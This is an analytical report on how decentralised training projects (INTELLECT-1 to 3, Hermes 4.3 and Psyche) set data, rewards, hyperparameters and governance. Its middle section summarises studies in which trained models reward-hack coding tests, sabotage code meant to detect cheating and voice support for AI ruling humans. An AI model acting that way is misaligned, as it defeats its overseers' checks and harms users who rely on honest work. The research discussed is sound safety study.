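| Dataset | Examples | Tokens (billion) | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,900,000 | 94.3 | 43% |
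| Mathematics | 2,000,000 | 78.1 | 36% |
| Science | 310,000 | 32.0 | 15% |
| General chat | 952,000 | 8.4 | 4% |
| Use of tools | 800,000 | 3.8 | 2% |
| Following instructions | 54,000 | 0.4 | under 1% |

Prime Intellect kept the "natural ratios" of the datasets rather than setting these proportions itself, so whoever had generated more text got more influence. Nvidia published the code, mathematics, science and tool data, and a group called a-m-team published the chat and instruction data. Both had taken reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

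The second stage was smaller and taught the model to use tools and keep track of long tasks. It added two open datasets and 38,400 examples that Prime Intellect had generated from RL environments, again using DeepSeek-R1-0528 to write the answers. Prime Intellect also filtered this stage's data for English.

DeepSeek's model was therefore the main example that INTELLECT-3 learned to imitate. For most of the data this hardly affects values, since a correct proof reads much the same whoever writes it. It matters more for the 952,000 chat examples. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. Whether INTELLECT-3 picked up any of this depends on how many of the chat examples touch on such subjects, which Senghaas and colleagues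 do not discuss. I would guess the number is small, because people collect such datasets to teach helpful conversation, not politics, but the dataset is public and searching it for a few place names would give a first answer.

Prime Intellect also decided that INTELLECT-3 should always reason before it answers. The fine-tuning data consist almost entirely of answers with reasoning, the conversation format starts every reply with a marker that opens the reasoning, and users have no setting to shorten it. Users of Hermes 4.3 can switch reasoning on and off.

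### Training Hermes to refuse less

Of the two companies, only Nous Research has published a goal for its model's values. Its model card, *Hermes 4.3*, describes the model as "aligned to **you**" and neutral in its general outlook. Nous wants the model to adopt the values of whoever is using it, and wrote its own test, RefusalBench, to measure progress toward that goal. The score is the percentage of requests the model answers from a set that other models commonly refuse.

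Hermes 4.3 answered 74.6% of the requests without reasoning and 72.3% with it. In the same table, GPT-4o answered 17.7%, DeepSeek's R1 16.7% and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B 4.8%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 21.7%. Nous post-trained that model to make Hermes 4 405B, which answered about twice as many, 43.2%, without reasoning.

Nous created RefusalBench, and its own model has the top score. A higher score only means that the model complies more often, so helping a novelist with a murder scene counts the same as helping someone plan a murder. Some people will therefore see the model's 74.6% as a success and others as a fault. Nous's description of the model as neutral is also open to dispute, because a model that takes on its user's values puts the user's interests ahead of those of anyone the user might harm.

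According to the model card, Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 on about 5 million examples (roughly 60 billion tokens), compared with 1 million examples for Hermes 3. Nous followed the Hermes 4 recipe for the centralised version, which the Psyche version beat on all 12 benchmarks in the card, by 0.4 to 5 points. Neither the card nor the release post compares the two versions on refusals.

### INTELLECT-2's tasks and its reward formula

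Jaghouar and colleagues gathered 285,000 tasks for INTELLECT-2, 259,000 in mathematics and 26,000 in Python programming. The mathematics tasks came from two public collections, NuminaMath-1.5 and DeepScaleR, and the programming tasks came from SYNTHETIC-1, a dataset Prime Intellect had put together in an earlier project.

Scoring was all or nothing. A mathematical answer earned 1 if the checker found it equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and a program earned 1 only if it passed every test. Jaghouar and colleagues gave no partial credit in order to discourage reward hacking. Some tests are visible in the task description, and a model that earned points for each one could learn to memorise the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

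Many of the tasks in such collections teach a model nothing, because it always solves them or never does. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the DeepScaleR problems, its rewards barely improved. They then had the original model attempt every problem eight times and trained only on those it solved between one and four times, and the rewards rose clearly. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model to filter the tasks for INTELLECT-2. During that run, a second filter kept requesting answers until a batch contained enough tasks with mixed results.

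The filter made sense as engineering, but it meant that a small DeepSeek model's results helped determine which problems the much larger QwQ-32B trained on. A problem that was moderately difficult for the small model could be trivial for QwQ-32B, and the filter may have removed problems that would have challenged QwQ-32B because the small model failed them all eight times. The filter used during the run could discard the trivial problems but could not restore the ones already removed.

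Prime Intellect also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks. Every prompt therefore ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, which was between 2,000 and 10,000 in the main run, and under the reward formula given earlier, each token above or below that number cost 0.0003 of the reward. The rewards for some possible answers are:

| Answer | Target length | Calculation | Total reward |
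|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 4,000 | 1 − 0.0003 × 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 2,000 | 1 − 0.0003 × 4,000 | −0.2 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 2,000 | 0 − 0.0003 × 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 10,000 | 1 − 0.0003 × 7,000 | −1.1 |
| Wrong, 8,000 tokens | 10,000 | 0 − 0.0003 × 2,000 | −0.6 |

A correct answer that misses the target length by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Because training compares attempts at the same task with each other, this could favor wrong answers. Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens, and of 16 attempts 8 are correct at 6,000 tokens and 8 are wrong at 2,000. The correct answers each earn −0.2 and the wrong ones 0. The average is −0.1, so the update makes the wrong answers more likely.

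The formula also penalizes an answer for falling short of the requested length. In the fourth row of the table, a correct solution that used 3,000 tokens when the prompt asked for 10,000 scores worse than a wrong solution that used 8,000. A user who asks for 10,000 tokens of thought probably wants a careful answer and wouldn't mind getting it early.

In practice the length reward had little effect. The length penalties shrank much more slowly than in trials with smaller models, and INTELLECT-2 did not learn to keep to the requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that the runs may have been too short or the weight on length too low. They then tested the finished model only with a target of 10,000 tokens. The published reward formula is therefore good evidence of what Prime Intellect wanted, but not of how INTELLECT-2 behaves.

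INTELLECT-2's 1.9-point drop on IFEval, which Jaghouar and colleagues blamed on the narrow choice of tasks, is also hard to interpret. The two versions of Hermes 4.3 seem to have learned from the same data, yet a change of optimizer and hardware left them 4 points apart on the same test, at 77.9 and 73.9. INTELLECT-2's smaller drop could easily have a similarly mundane cause.

### INTELLECT-3's environments

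For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect widened the range of tasks from two domains to six.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Origin of the tasks | How answers earn a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 29,300 | MegaScience | Rule-based check and a language model as judge |
| Mathematics | 21,200 | Skywork-OR1, AceReason-Math, DAPO and ORZ-Hard | Rule-based check, then a judge for answers marked wrong |
| Logic puzzles and games | 11,600 | SynLogic | Checkers adapted from SynLogic |
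| Code | 8,600 | Mostly Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 | Up to 15 tests per problem |
| Deep research | 2,200 | Z.ai's DeepDive | 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one |
| Software engineering | Not given | Issues in GitHub projects | The project's own tests |

The five domains with published sizes add up to 72,900 tasks, about a quarter of INTELLECT-2's number. Much of the difference between the two sets of tasks is in how the model works on them. In deep research it can use a search engine and open web pages, and in software engineering it gets up to 200 turns to explore a project, run commands and edit files before its solution is tested.

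Rule-based checkers often reject correct mathematics answers because the model has written them in an unexpected form. Senghaas and colleagues found enough of these errors that they used CompassVerifier-7B, a model the OpenCompass project trained to compare answers, to recheck every answer the rules had marked wrong. This generally makes scoring fairer, but if the judge wrongly accepts an answer, the model earns a reward for it, and nothing rechecks the answers that the rules accepted. During long training, a model may learn to favour phrasings that the judge tends to accept. Senghaas and colleagues give no error rate for the judge and don't name the model that judges science answers.

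The sizes in the table don't show how much each domain counted, because tasks from a small set can appear in training many times. Senghaas and colleagues write that they "carefully tuned" the mix to balance performance across domains, but they give no weights and don't define balance. During training they tracked the model on two years of AIME, LiveCodeBench, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, so these scores are probably the best guide to what they were balancing. All five test knowledge or problem solving. The team might have chosen a different mix if it had also tracked, for example, how the model responds to someone in distress.

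Deep research and software engineering seem to have had a modest share of the mix, since Senghaas and colleagues expect further gains from including more of both and say in the release post that training is continuing with more weight on such tasks.

Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a website where anyone can publish an RL environment. The technical report describes INTELLECT-3's environments as open-source contributions to the Hub, but all seven training environments are under the company's own account. Prime Intellect's staff wrote or adapted the code that runs the tasks and assigns the rewards. They chose most of the raw material from work that outsiders had published for general use, including the maths problems, the logic puzzles, the research questions and the software that two of the environments use to let a model work on a code project.

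By the time of the release, the Hub held more than 500 environments, in areas including law, finance, tax and theorem proving. INTELLECT-3 used only a small fraction of them, and Senghaas and colleagues describe training on a broader set of community environments as the next step. Some community work may also have reached the model through the second fine-tuning stage, whose synthetic examples came from other environments on the Hub, but the report doesn't identify those environments.

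### Whether mathematics and code are neutral about values

Several experiments from 2025 show when rewarding correct mathematics and working code changes a model's values and when it does not. Such rewards seem neutral because an equation has the same solution for everyone.

The best-known counterexample is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples included nothing about ethics or politics. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers favoured AI ruling humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions. The researchers saw a weaker version of the effect in an open Qwen coding model with 32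 billion parameters, the same size as INTELLECT-2.

Two controls matter more for Prime Intellect. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the broad change came from learning to betray the user in a small way, not from learning to program. Most of INTELLECT-2's and INTELLECT-3's tasks are honest problems with honest solutions, so on this evidence they should have little effect on a model's wider behaviour.

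In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples and might discover how to cheat. Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also showed more misaligned behaviour on tests, including kinds the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. If they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misaligned behaviour disappeared.

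By this account, a coding environment's effect on values depends on whether the scoring program rewards dishonest work. Prime Intellect gave no partial credit in INTELLECT-2, which removed one way to cheat, so that decision was about values as much as accuracy. INTELLECT-3's software engineering tasks are riskier, because a model that can edit files and run commands inside a project has far more ways to pass the tests without fixing the problem than one that submits a single program. Senghaas and colleagues don't report how often their model cheated, or whether they checked for cheating.

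Anthropic's researchers deliberately told their model about the cheats and chose tasks that allowed them, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model. But it shows that scoring code can teach a model moral lessons that the people who wrote the code never intended.

Values may also enter a model through text that looks neutral. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. The student became fond of owls. The researchers then had a misaligned teacher write solutions to school mathematics problems and removed anything wrong or suspicious. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions.

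The effect disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. INTELLECT-3 trained on billions of tokens of DeepSeek's mathematics but began as a Z.ai model, so traits hidden in DeepSeek's proofs probably didn't carry over. The same goes for INTELLECT-1, which learned from Llama. The students could still learn whatever their teachers' text or probabilities openly expressed, such as tone, opinions and readiness to refuse.

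If training on mathematics and code mostly leaves a model's values alone, the values from earlier stages survive. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky compared how pretraining and fine-tuning affect cognitive biases. They took two open models with different pretraining, swapped their fine-tuning datasets, and measured about 30 biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their fine-tuning data. The result is only a rough guide to values, because fine-tuning examples address political views and refusals much more directly than biases in judgement.

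*Value Drifts* (2025), by Mehar Bhatia, Shravan Nayak and colleagues, tracked which side Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on contested subjects throughout post-training. Supervised fine-tuning did most to set the models' positions, and preference tuning with popular datasets rarely changed them afterwards. One reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets often express similar values, so the models have little to learn from comparing them.

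If this holds for the models here, Arcee's 16 fine-tuning runs shaped INTELLECT-1's opinions more than its 8 preference-tuning runs did. The 952,000 chat examples with DeepSeek's reasoning make up only 4% of the tokens in INTELLECT-3's first stage, but they probably influenced its opinions more than all the puzzles and proofs in the reinforcement learning stage. INTELLECT-2 had no new supervised fine-tuning, so it keeps the positions that QwQ-32B had when Alibaba released it.

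## Setting hyperparameters and starting, changing or stopping a run

After the data and tasks are chosen, someone still has to launch the run, admit machines to it, set its hyperparameters and decide when to stop. In an ordinary data centre, the staff who operate the cluster do all of this. A pooled run uses machines that the coordinating organisation doesn't own, so it needs a system for directing them, and whoever controls that system controls the run.

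### Prime Intellect's ledger and orchestrator

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect built a system that let the people training the model check each node's health, read its logs and send it new tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues compare the system to a decentralised version of SLURM, a program that assigns jobs on many supercomputers.

The system kept its records on a decentralised ledger. Each run was a "compute pool" on this ledger, with a recorded owner. The owner and all the compute contributors had cryptographic addresses, which are accounts whose holders can sign messages that others can check but not forge. A machine joined a pool in five steps:

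1. The contributor installed Prime Intellect's worker software, which checked the GPU, memory, storage and internet connection.
2. If the machine was suitable, the software sent its details to the discovery service, a directory that only authorised components could read, and registered the machine on the ledger.
3. The machine waited. It had no address to apply to, because Prime Intellect hid the orchestrator from newcomers to protect it from floods of requests.
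4. The orchestrator, which checked the directory at intervals, sent the machine an invitation. A signature on it tied the machine's address to that particular pool.
5. The ledger validated the invitation, and the machine became an active contributor.

From then on, the machine sent the orchestrator a regular signal called a heartbeat, and the orchestrator replied with a task if there was one. The task specified the program to run, its start command and its settings. Machines therefore fetched their own work, which helps when they come and go, but they could not choose among tasks. A counter showed which training step still needed rollouts, and they worked on that step.

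A machine that missed too many heartbeats disappeared from the ledger, but it could register again and wait for another invitation. Prime Intellect also evicted machines that submitted bad work. The servers that distributed the weights refused connections from any machine outside the current pool.

INTELLECT-2 was permissionless in that the orchestrator invited suitable machines without anyone approving their owners. But Prime Intellect owned the orchestrator, so the company could have stopped the invitations or sent every machine a different program, and a contributor who objected could only leave. The ledger recorded how much work each contributor had done, but Jaghouar and colleagues describe no way for anyone to use that record to vote or to replace the pool's owner.

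Prime Intellect acknowledged that centralising the orchestrator and discovery service made coordination simpler but created single points of failure and required a degree of trust that might not suit a more permissionless network. It planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system built on a distributed hash table, a directory split across many machines. It is unclear whether the company finished this work, which it did not need for INTELLECT-3 because it trained that model on one cluster.

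The redesign would have removed the central directory and made the network harder to take down. But someone would still have had to write the tasks, and the plan doesn't give that job to contributors. One company could still have sent its instructions over the peer-to-peer network.

In Prime Intellect's hosted training business, the right to start a run depends on the right to use GPUs. According to the company's documentation page *Create Dedicated Run*, the service rejects a request for a dedicated run unless the person or team making it has an allocation on a registered cluster. Customers with an allocation submit their own configuration, including the RL environments, and the service checks it for errors and against limits on GPU use. These customers can therefore decide what to train, whereas contributors who supplied GPUs to INTELLECT-2 could not decide anything about the training.

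INTELLECT-1 used a simpler arrangement. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, every node sent a heartbeat signal to a central store every 2 seconds, and the software dropped any node that sent none for 6 seconds. All the nodes were on one virtual private network, which lets distant computers communicate as if they were in the same building. The administrator of such a network controls which computers are on it, and here the administrator was very probably Prime Intellect.

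New nodes joined INTELLECT-1 every few days. The existing nodes stopped training for 30 to 60 minutes while a new node copied the current weights. Jaghouar and colleagues had also tried letting the existing nodes keep training, which worked but caused small jumps in the new nodes' loss, so they chose the more cautious method.

### Psyche's coordinator contract

Psyche gives much of this work to the coordinator contract, a program on the Solana blockchain. Many independent computers run copies of it, so no single operator can quietly alter its records. Nous Research describes the contract as an "authority for the state of the training run". It stores information about the run and the list of participants, and moves the run from one phase to the next. It also supplies the random numbers used both to assign data to machines and to select witnesses, the machines that confirm that the others are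 working.

Training on Psyche runs in epochs of, for example, 500 steps. At the start of an epoch, the contract waits until a minimum number of machines has joined. These machines load the current model and begin training. If too few of them remain, or too few witnesses report, the contract ends the epoch early. Some of the machines then save a copy of the model, upload it to Hugging Face and send the contract a link, and the contract waits for enough machines again.

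Similarly, when a machine crashes and goes silent, the others report it to the contract, which removes it after enough reports. The remaining machines then redo its share of the data. LambdaClass, an engineering company that helps build Psyche, says in its announcement *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that a run that has lost too many machines stays paused until new ones join.

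All these rules depend on numbers that someone chose, such as the minimum number of machines and the length of an epoch. Each run also has its own settings. For example, turning on quantize_1bit makes nodes send only the signs of their updates. Nous Research's architecture post doesn't explain who may write these settings, create a run, pause it by hand or replace the contract's code.

A Solana program acts only when someone sends it a signed instruction, and developers normally restrict sensitive instructions to particular accounts. If Psyche's contract accepted them from anyone, a stranger could change the settings halfway through a run. Some account almost certainly holds these powers, and it probably belongs to Nous or to the Psyche Foundation, whose members include two of Nous's co-founders.

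Solana also lets the account that installs a program replace its code later, unless that account gives up the power. Nous had good reason to keep it, because it was still developing Psyche's core functions when it announced the test network and substantially improved the code afterwards. Anyone can check whether Nous kept the power, because Psyche's code is public and Solana's records show which account, if any, can upgrade a program.

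The table compares the two systems. The entries marked "probably" are inferences.

| Action | INTELLECT-2 | Psyche |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run | Owner of the compute pool | Probably Nous |
| Admit a machine | Orchestrator, by signed invitation | Nous, by approving suppliers on the test network |
| Assign work | Orchestrator | Coordinator contract, at random |
| Pause for lack of machines | Not described | Coordinator contract, automatically |
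| Pause for other reasons | Probably Prime Intellect | Probably Nous |
| Change the settings | Prime Intellect | Probably Nous |
| Replace the control software | Prime Intellect | Probably Nous |

### The claim of "no human intermediary"

Nous Research's claim that Psyche coordinates its runs "with no human intermediary" seems accurate within an epoch, because no employee chooses which machine trains on which text, counts the machines or decides that one has crashed. On INTELLECT-2, a server controlled by Prime Intellect did the equivalent work. Psyche therefore removed one way for a company to favour or exclude a machine mid-run.

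Before the test network opened, Nous Research said in *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* that it would at first admit only approved machines and screen suppliers centrally, then move to a permissionless network over time. It asked people who wanted to join to send an email. The owner of a new home computer started a Nous Research forum thread, last active in October 2025, by asking what the odds were of contributing computing power in a meaningful way.

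Approved machines could join any run on the network if they worked fast enough. This choice became more useful when Nous began to train several models in parallel, because an owner who preferred one data mix could in principle have assigned a machine to the model trained on it. However, owners could choose only from the runs that Nous decided to offer.

People at the company also chose the runs' datasets and base models. The contract carries out a run once it has the settings, and it has no procedure for collecting the machine owners' opinions of them.

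The phrase "no human intermediary" probably comes from cryptocurrency, where it means that two people can exchange money without a bank between them. It fairly describes how machines on Psyche exchange results, but it would be misleading as a description of who directs a run. Someone who sends a cryptocurrency payment chooses the amount and the recipient, and the network only carries it out. GPU owners on Psyche choose when to join and leave, but Nous chooses what their GPUs are used for.

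### Who set the hyperparameters

Prime Intellect and its co-authors set the hyperparameters for the INTELLECT runs. Jaghouar and colleagues describe trials with smaller models, and settings that they changed after training became unstable, without mentioning suggestions from people who supplied GPUs. These are some of the settings for the first two models:

| Run | Setting | Value | What it controls | Bearing on values |
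|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Local steps between averages | 100 | How often nodes combine their work | None to speak of |
| INTELLECT-1 | Learning rate | 0.000075 | Size of each change to the weights | Slight |
| INTELLECT-2 | Learning rate | 0.0000003 | Size of each change to the weights | Some, by preserving inherited habits |
| INTELLECT-2 | Gradient clipping | 0.1 | Upper limit on the gradient for one update | Slight |
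| INTELLECT-2 | Cap for bad answers (δ) | 4 | How hard training pushes away from a bad answer | Slight |
| INTELLECT-2 | Weight of the length penalty (α) | 0.0003 | Price of missing the requested length | Direct |
| INTELLECT-2 | Weight of the KL penalty | 0.001 | Price of departing from the starting model | Direct but weak |

Most of the settings for INTELLECT-2 exist to keep training from failing. In trials with models of its size, gradients grew steadily and the models eventually collapsed. The cap δ addresses one cause. When training pushes a model away from a bad answer, it multiplies the answer's adjusted score by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The original method sets no upper limit on this ratio for bad answers, so an adjusted score of −0.25 and a ratio of 100 give a term of −25, which can outweigh everything else in the batch. Setting δ to 4 limits the ratio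 to 4, which makes the term −1. Jaghouar and colleagues report that training became much more stable with the cap.

A setting such as δ could affect what a model values only by accident, but the weight of a penalty sets the trade-off between two kinds of behaviour. The length penalty did this for correctness and following length instructions, and the KL penalty does it for gaining new skill and staying faithful to the old model.

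KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of mismatch that Arcee's distillation of Llama used. In this kind of reinforcement learning, it compares the model in training with the one it started from, which was QwQ-32B for INTELLECT-2:

penalty = 0.001 × Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a token, and q is the probability that QwQ-32B gives to it. Suppose QwQ-32B begins an answer with "First" 60% of the time and with some other word 40% of the time, and training reverses these figures. The divergence is about 0.08 and the penalty about 0.00008. If training instead lowers the probability of "First" to 1%, the penalty is still only about 0.0009. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. The penalty and the reward enter the calculation in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but a coefficient of 0.001 is a light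 restraint.

A larger weight would have kept INTELLECT-2 closer to Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Jaghouar and colleagues tried larger weights but rejected them because they slowed learning and only delayed the collapse. They were deciding how much of QwQ-32B's behaviour to give up for better mathematics and programming, and they judged the result by stability and task rewards.

The penalty compares the two models only on the answers used in training, and INTELLECT-2's tasks were all mathematics and code. It therefore doesn't directly measure whether the model has become more willing to help with a burglary. It probably still preserved some of QwQ-32B's refusals by limiting how far the weights moved. The learning rate, 250 times smaller than INTELLECT-1's, also limited that movement. INTELLECT-1 started from random weights, so it had no earlier behavior to preserve.

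Nous Research similarly chose the size and architecture of Consilience. It settled on 40 billion parameters so that the finished model would run on an Nvidia 3090, a graphics card for gamers. The weights fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory only when compressed. At half a byte each, they take up 20 gigabytes. Nous took the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates words to one another, from DeepSeek's V3, but rejected V3's mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token.

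These choices affect whom Consilience could serve, since a model that runs at home can answer questions without a company seeing them. They have little bearing on what it would refuse or which opinions it would favour. Nous did not ask contributors whether they wanted a model that runs at home, including any who contributed a GPU because they liked the idea.

### How contributors could affect the amount of training

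INTELLECT-1's learning-rate schedule gave compute contributors an influence that its other settings did not. Many developers use a schedule that lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. Leaving aside a short warm-up, the formula is:

rate = peak rate × ½ × (1 + cos(π × tokens so far / total tokens))

The learning rate formula includes the total number of training tokens, so the developer has to know that total at the start. After 800 billion tokens, the learning rate would be about 10% of its peak if the total were 1 trillion, and about 45% if it were 1.5 trillion. If a developer planned for 1 trillion tokens and received more GPUs late in the run, the learning rate would already be close to zero.

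Jaghouar and colleagues instead kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lowered it only in the final 20% of training. They say this let them adjust the number of training tokens to the compute people contributed. With enough GPUs for 1.5 trillion tokens, they could have kept the rate constant until 1.2 trillion and then begun the final phase. The schedule follows a 2024 paper by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, including Elie Bakouch. Bakouch also helped Prime Intellect with the data, so he may have suggested the schedule.

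More contributions could therefore have meant a longer run, which usually produces a more capable model, but they could not have changed the training data. The run ended after 42 days at 1 trillion tokens. Such a round number was probably Prime Intellect's target, so contributors may have affected the finish date more than the amount of training.

Contributors had even less effect on the pace of INTELLECT-2, at least in the trial with short target lengths. Jaghouar and colleagues report that enough checked rollouts for one step were ready about 22 minutes after the new weights went out. The trusted cluster needed about the same time to train on a batch. Extra outside GPUs would have produced rollouts sooner, but the cluster would have had little spare time to train on them.

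Jaghouar and colleagues don't explain why they stopped INTELLECT-2's main run when they did. All the runs took place within two weeks, so Prime Intellect may have planned a fixed period. It may also have stopped the run because of the risk of collapse. In the trials, a measure of randomness in the models' answers began to rise after about 150 steps, and the models collapsed soon afterwards.

### Going back to an earlier copy

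Contributors could disrupt a run by leaving it. INTELLECT-1 once lost 4 of its 12 nodes simultaneously. DiLoCo tolerates the occasional loss of a node well, because the others can average their results without it. But Jaghouar and colleagues found that losing a third of the nodes at once could make training unstable, and they decided to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in the run.

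Returning to a checkpoint throws away all the training done since it was saved, including the work of the nodes that stayed. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how much they discarded. No rule triggered the return, so they appear to have made the decision themselves, case by case. On Psyche, if too few machines had been left, the contract's rule would have been to end the epoch, have the model saved and wait for more machines.

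Psyche's method makes the response to lost machines more predictable and leaves less to the coordinating organisation's judgement. But the contract counts machines and witnesses and doesn't measure the model's quality. If training went wrong with every machine present, someone would still have to notice and decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint.

The loss of the four nodes was probably a technical failure rather than a protest, but it gives an idea of what contributors could achieve by withdrawing together. They could have slowed the run and perhaps reduced the model's quality somewhat, but they could not have made Prime Intellect train a different model.

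### The end of Consilience

Nous Research stopped training Consilience long before the planned 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's compute estimates imply that the run trained on at most about 2.5 trillion. That would still be more than INTELLECT-1's 1 trillion, which fits Nous's claim that Consilience was the largest distributed pretraining run by both parameters and data.

Nous Research announced the move to other models in the same post that contains the "no human intermediary" claim. It said that Consilience had shown that training over the internet works at this scale, and that the company now wanted to focus on the quality of its models. The post describes the first Hermes 4 models, released in late August 2025, as already out and Hermes 4.3, released in early December, as planned, so it appeared between those dates. Nous does not say when training stopped or how many steps were completed.

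This is a sensible reason for a company to stop, since finishing the plan would have taken about seven times as much computation as the run had already used, for a model whose recipe Nous had begun to doubt. The announcement doesn't mention the raw or annealed versions that Nous had promised.

Nous doesn't mention a vote among the machines' owners or any consultation with them. The contract's automatic rules don't explain why the run ended, because they pause a run until enough machines return and never abandon it. Machines may have left, or Nous may have paused the run by hand or withdrawn GPUs that it was paying for. In each case, Nous decided not to continue. Contributors who disagreed would have had to start their own run from a saved copy of the weights and find GPUs for the remaining 17.5 trillion tokens.

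## How checks on contributors' work limit their choices

GPU owners had no vote on the recipes for these runs, but the computation happened on their machines, where they could change the software. Someone who disliked the recipe, or who wanted a reward for less work, could have joined and quietly done something else. A run that admits strangers therefore has to check what they send back. When Jaghouar and colleagues launched INTELLECT-2, they said that TOPLOC, a method for verifying a model's answers, allowed them to let anyone in the world contribute. The same checks also left honest contributors very little room for judgement.

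### One round of work in INTELLECT-2

A contributor's machine repeated this cycle throughout the run:

1. It downloaded the current weights in pieces, put them together and calculated a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If the result didn't match the checksum from the training cluster, the machine discarded the copy and tried the next version.
2. It calculated a seed, a number that fixes the outcome of a random draw. The seed determined which problems the machine had to work on.
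3. It generated answers and, alongside them, a TOPLOC proof, which is a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state as it wrote.
4. It scored the answers and uploaded everything to Prime Intellect's storage.
5. The upload created a record on the ledger, which prompted the trusted validators to begin checking. The training cluster used the files they accepted. If they rejected a file, Prime Intellect "slashed" the machine that had sent it and evicted it from the pool.

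Slashing is a term from cryptocurrency networks, where it normally means confiscating part of a deposit. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many machines they evicted from INTELLECT-2 or what its contributors could lose.

The checksum protected contributors from being penalized for honest work done with a damaged copy of the weights, which would have failed the later checks. It confirmed only that a contributor had the file the training cluster had sent out, not how the cluster had produced that file or whether it had used the answers it accepted. Contributors had no way to check Prime Intellect's work during the run that was equivalent to the company's checks on theirs.

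### How validators recognise an honest answer

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) addresses a commercial problem in which a customer pays a company to run a particular model and wants to know that it did. The company might save money by storing numbers less precisely, fine-tune the model to give it a bias, or add a hidden instruction to the customer's prompt. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect was in the position of the customer and the contributors were in that of the company. By this standard, a contributor who added an instruction to be more cautious would not have supplied what Prime Intellect asked for.

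The fingerprint uses the model's hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the model calculates before it chooses each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, saving the full lists takes 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens. TOPLOC saves only the 128 largest numbers from one list for every 32 tokens. It uses the largest numbers because different GPUs round slightly differently, and rounding affects small numbers much more than large ones.

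TOPLOC then compresses these numbers into the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose it kept only two numbers, 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7. The line

value = 2 × position + 4

passes through both points, so the machine can send just the 2 and the 4. A validator runs the same text through the correct model and finds its own largest numbers. If they are at positions 3 and 7, the formula gives 10 and 18, which should nearly match. If another model produced the fingerprint, the validator's largest numbers might be at positions 2 and 9, where the formula gives 8 and 22, and these probably won't match. With 128 points the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The calculation uses remainders after division to avoid rounding problems, and the whole fingerprint takes up 258 bytes.

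Validators have the finished answer, so they can process all of it in one pass instead of token by token. Jaghouar and colleagues say this can make checking an answer up to 100 times faster than generating it. Fingerprinting slowed the contributors' machines by about 1%.

The comparison has to tolerate some differences. With the settings Ong and colleagues recommend for INTELLECT-2's number format, a fingerprint fails if more than 38 of its 128 numbers differ in rough size, or if the finer digits of the others differ too much on average. In their tests on three models, including INTELLECT-1's chat version, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and never rejected honest work. These are the inventors' own tests, and an attacker who studied the method might find a change that it misses. Full mathematical proofs would give stronger guarantees but are currently far too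 slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

A fingerprint shows that the right model processed a text, but not that the model generated it. The validators therefore also checked the probability that the model assigned to each token, because a model's own text consists mostly of tokens it assigns a high probability, while text from another source contains many with a very low one. They also required each answer to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that had a probability above 10%, because contributors could have saved computation by cutting answers short.

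These checks reject work written by people as well as work generated by cheaper models. A mathematician who knew a more elegant proof than the model's couldn't have submitted it.

The scores were less well protected. Contributors' machines decided whether an answer was right, by comparing it with the reference answer or by running the program. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a check that the reported scores fell within preset limits, but they don't describe rescoring the answers. Rescoring a mathematics answer takes almost no computation, so the validators may have done it anyway.

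### Random inspections and the motive for cheating

Validators inspected only a random sample of the uploads, and they usually finished within a minute. If they inspect a share q of the files, the probability of catching a machine that sends n bad ones is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Jaghouar and colleagues don't say what share of files was checked. If it was 10%, a machine that sent 20 bad files had an 88% chance of being caught.

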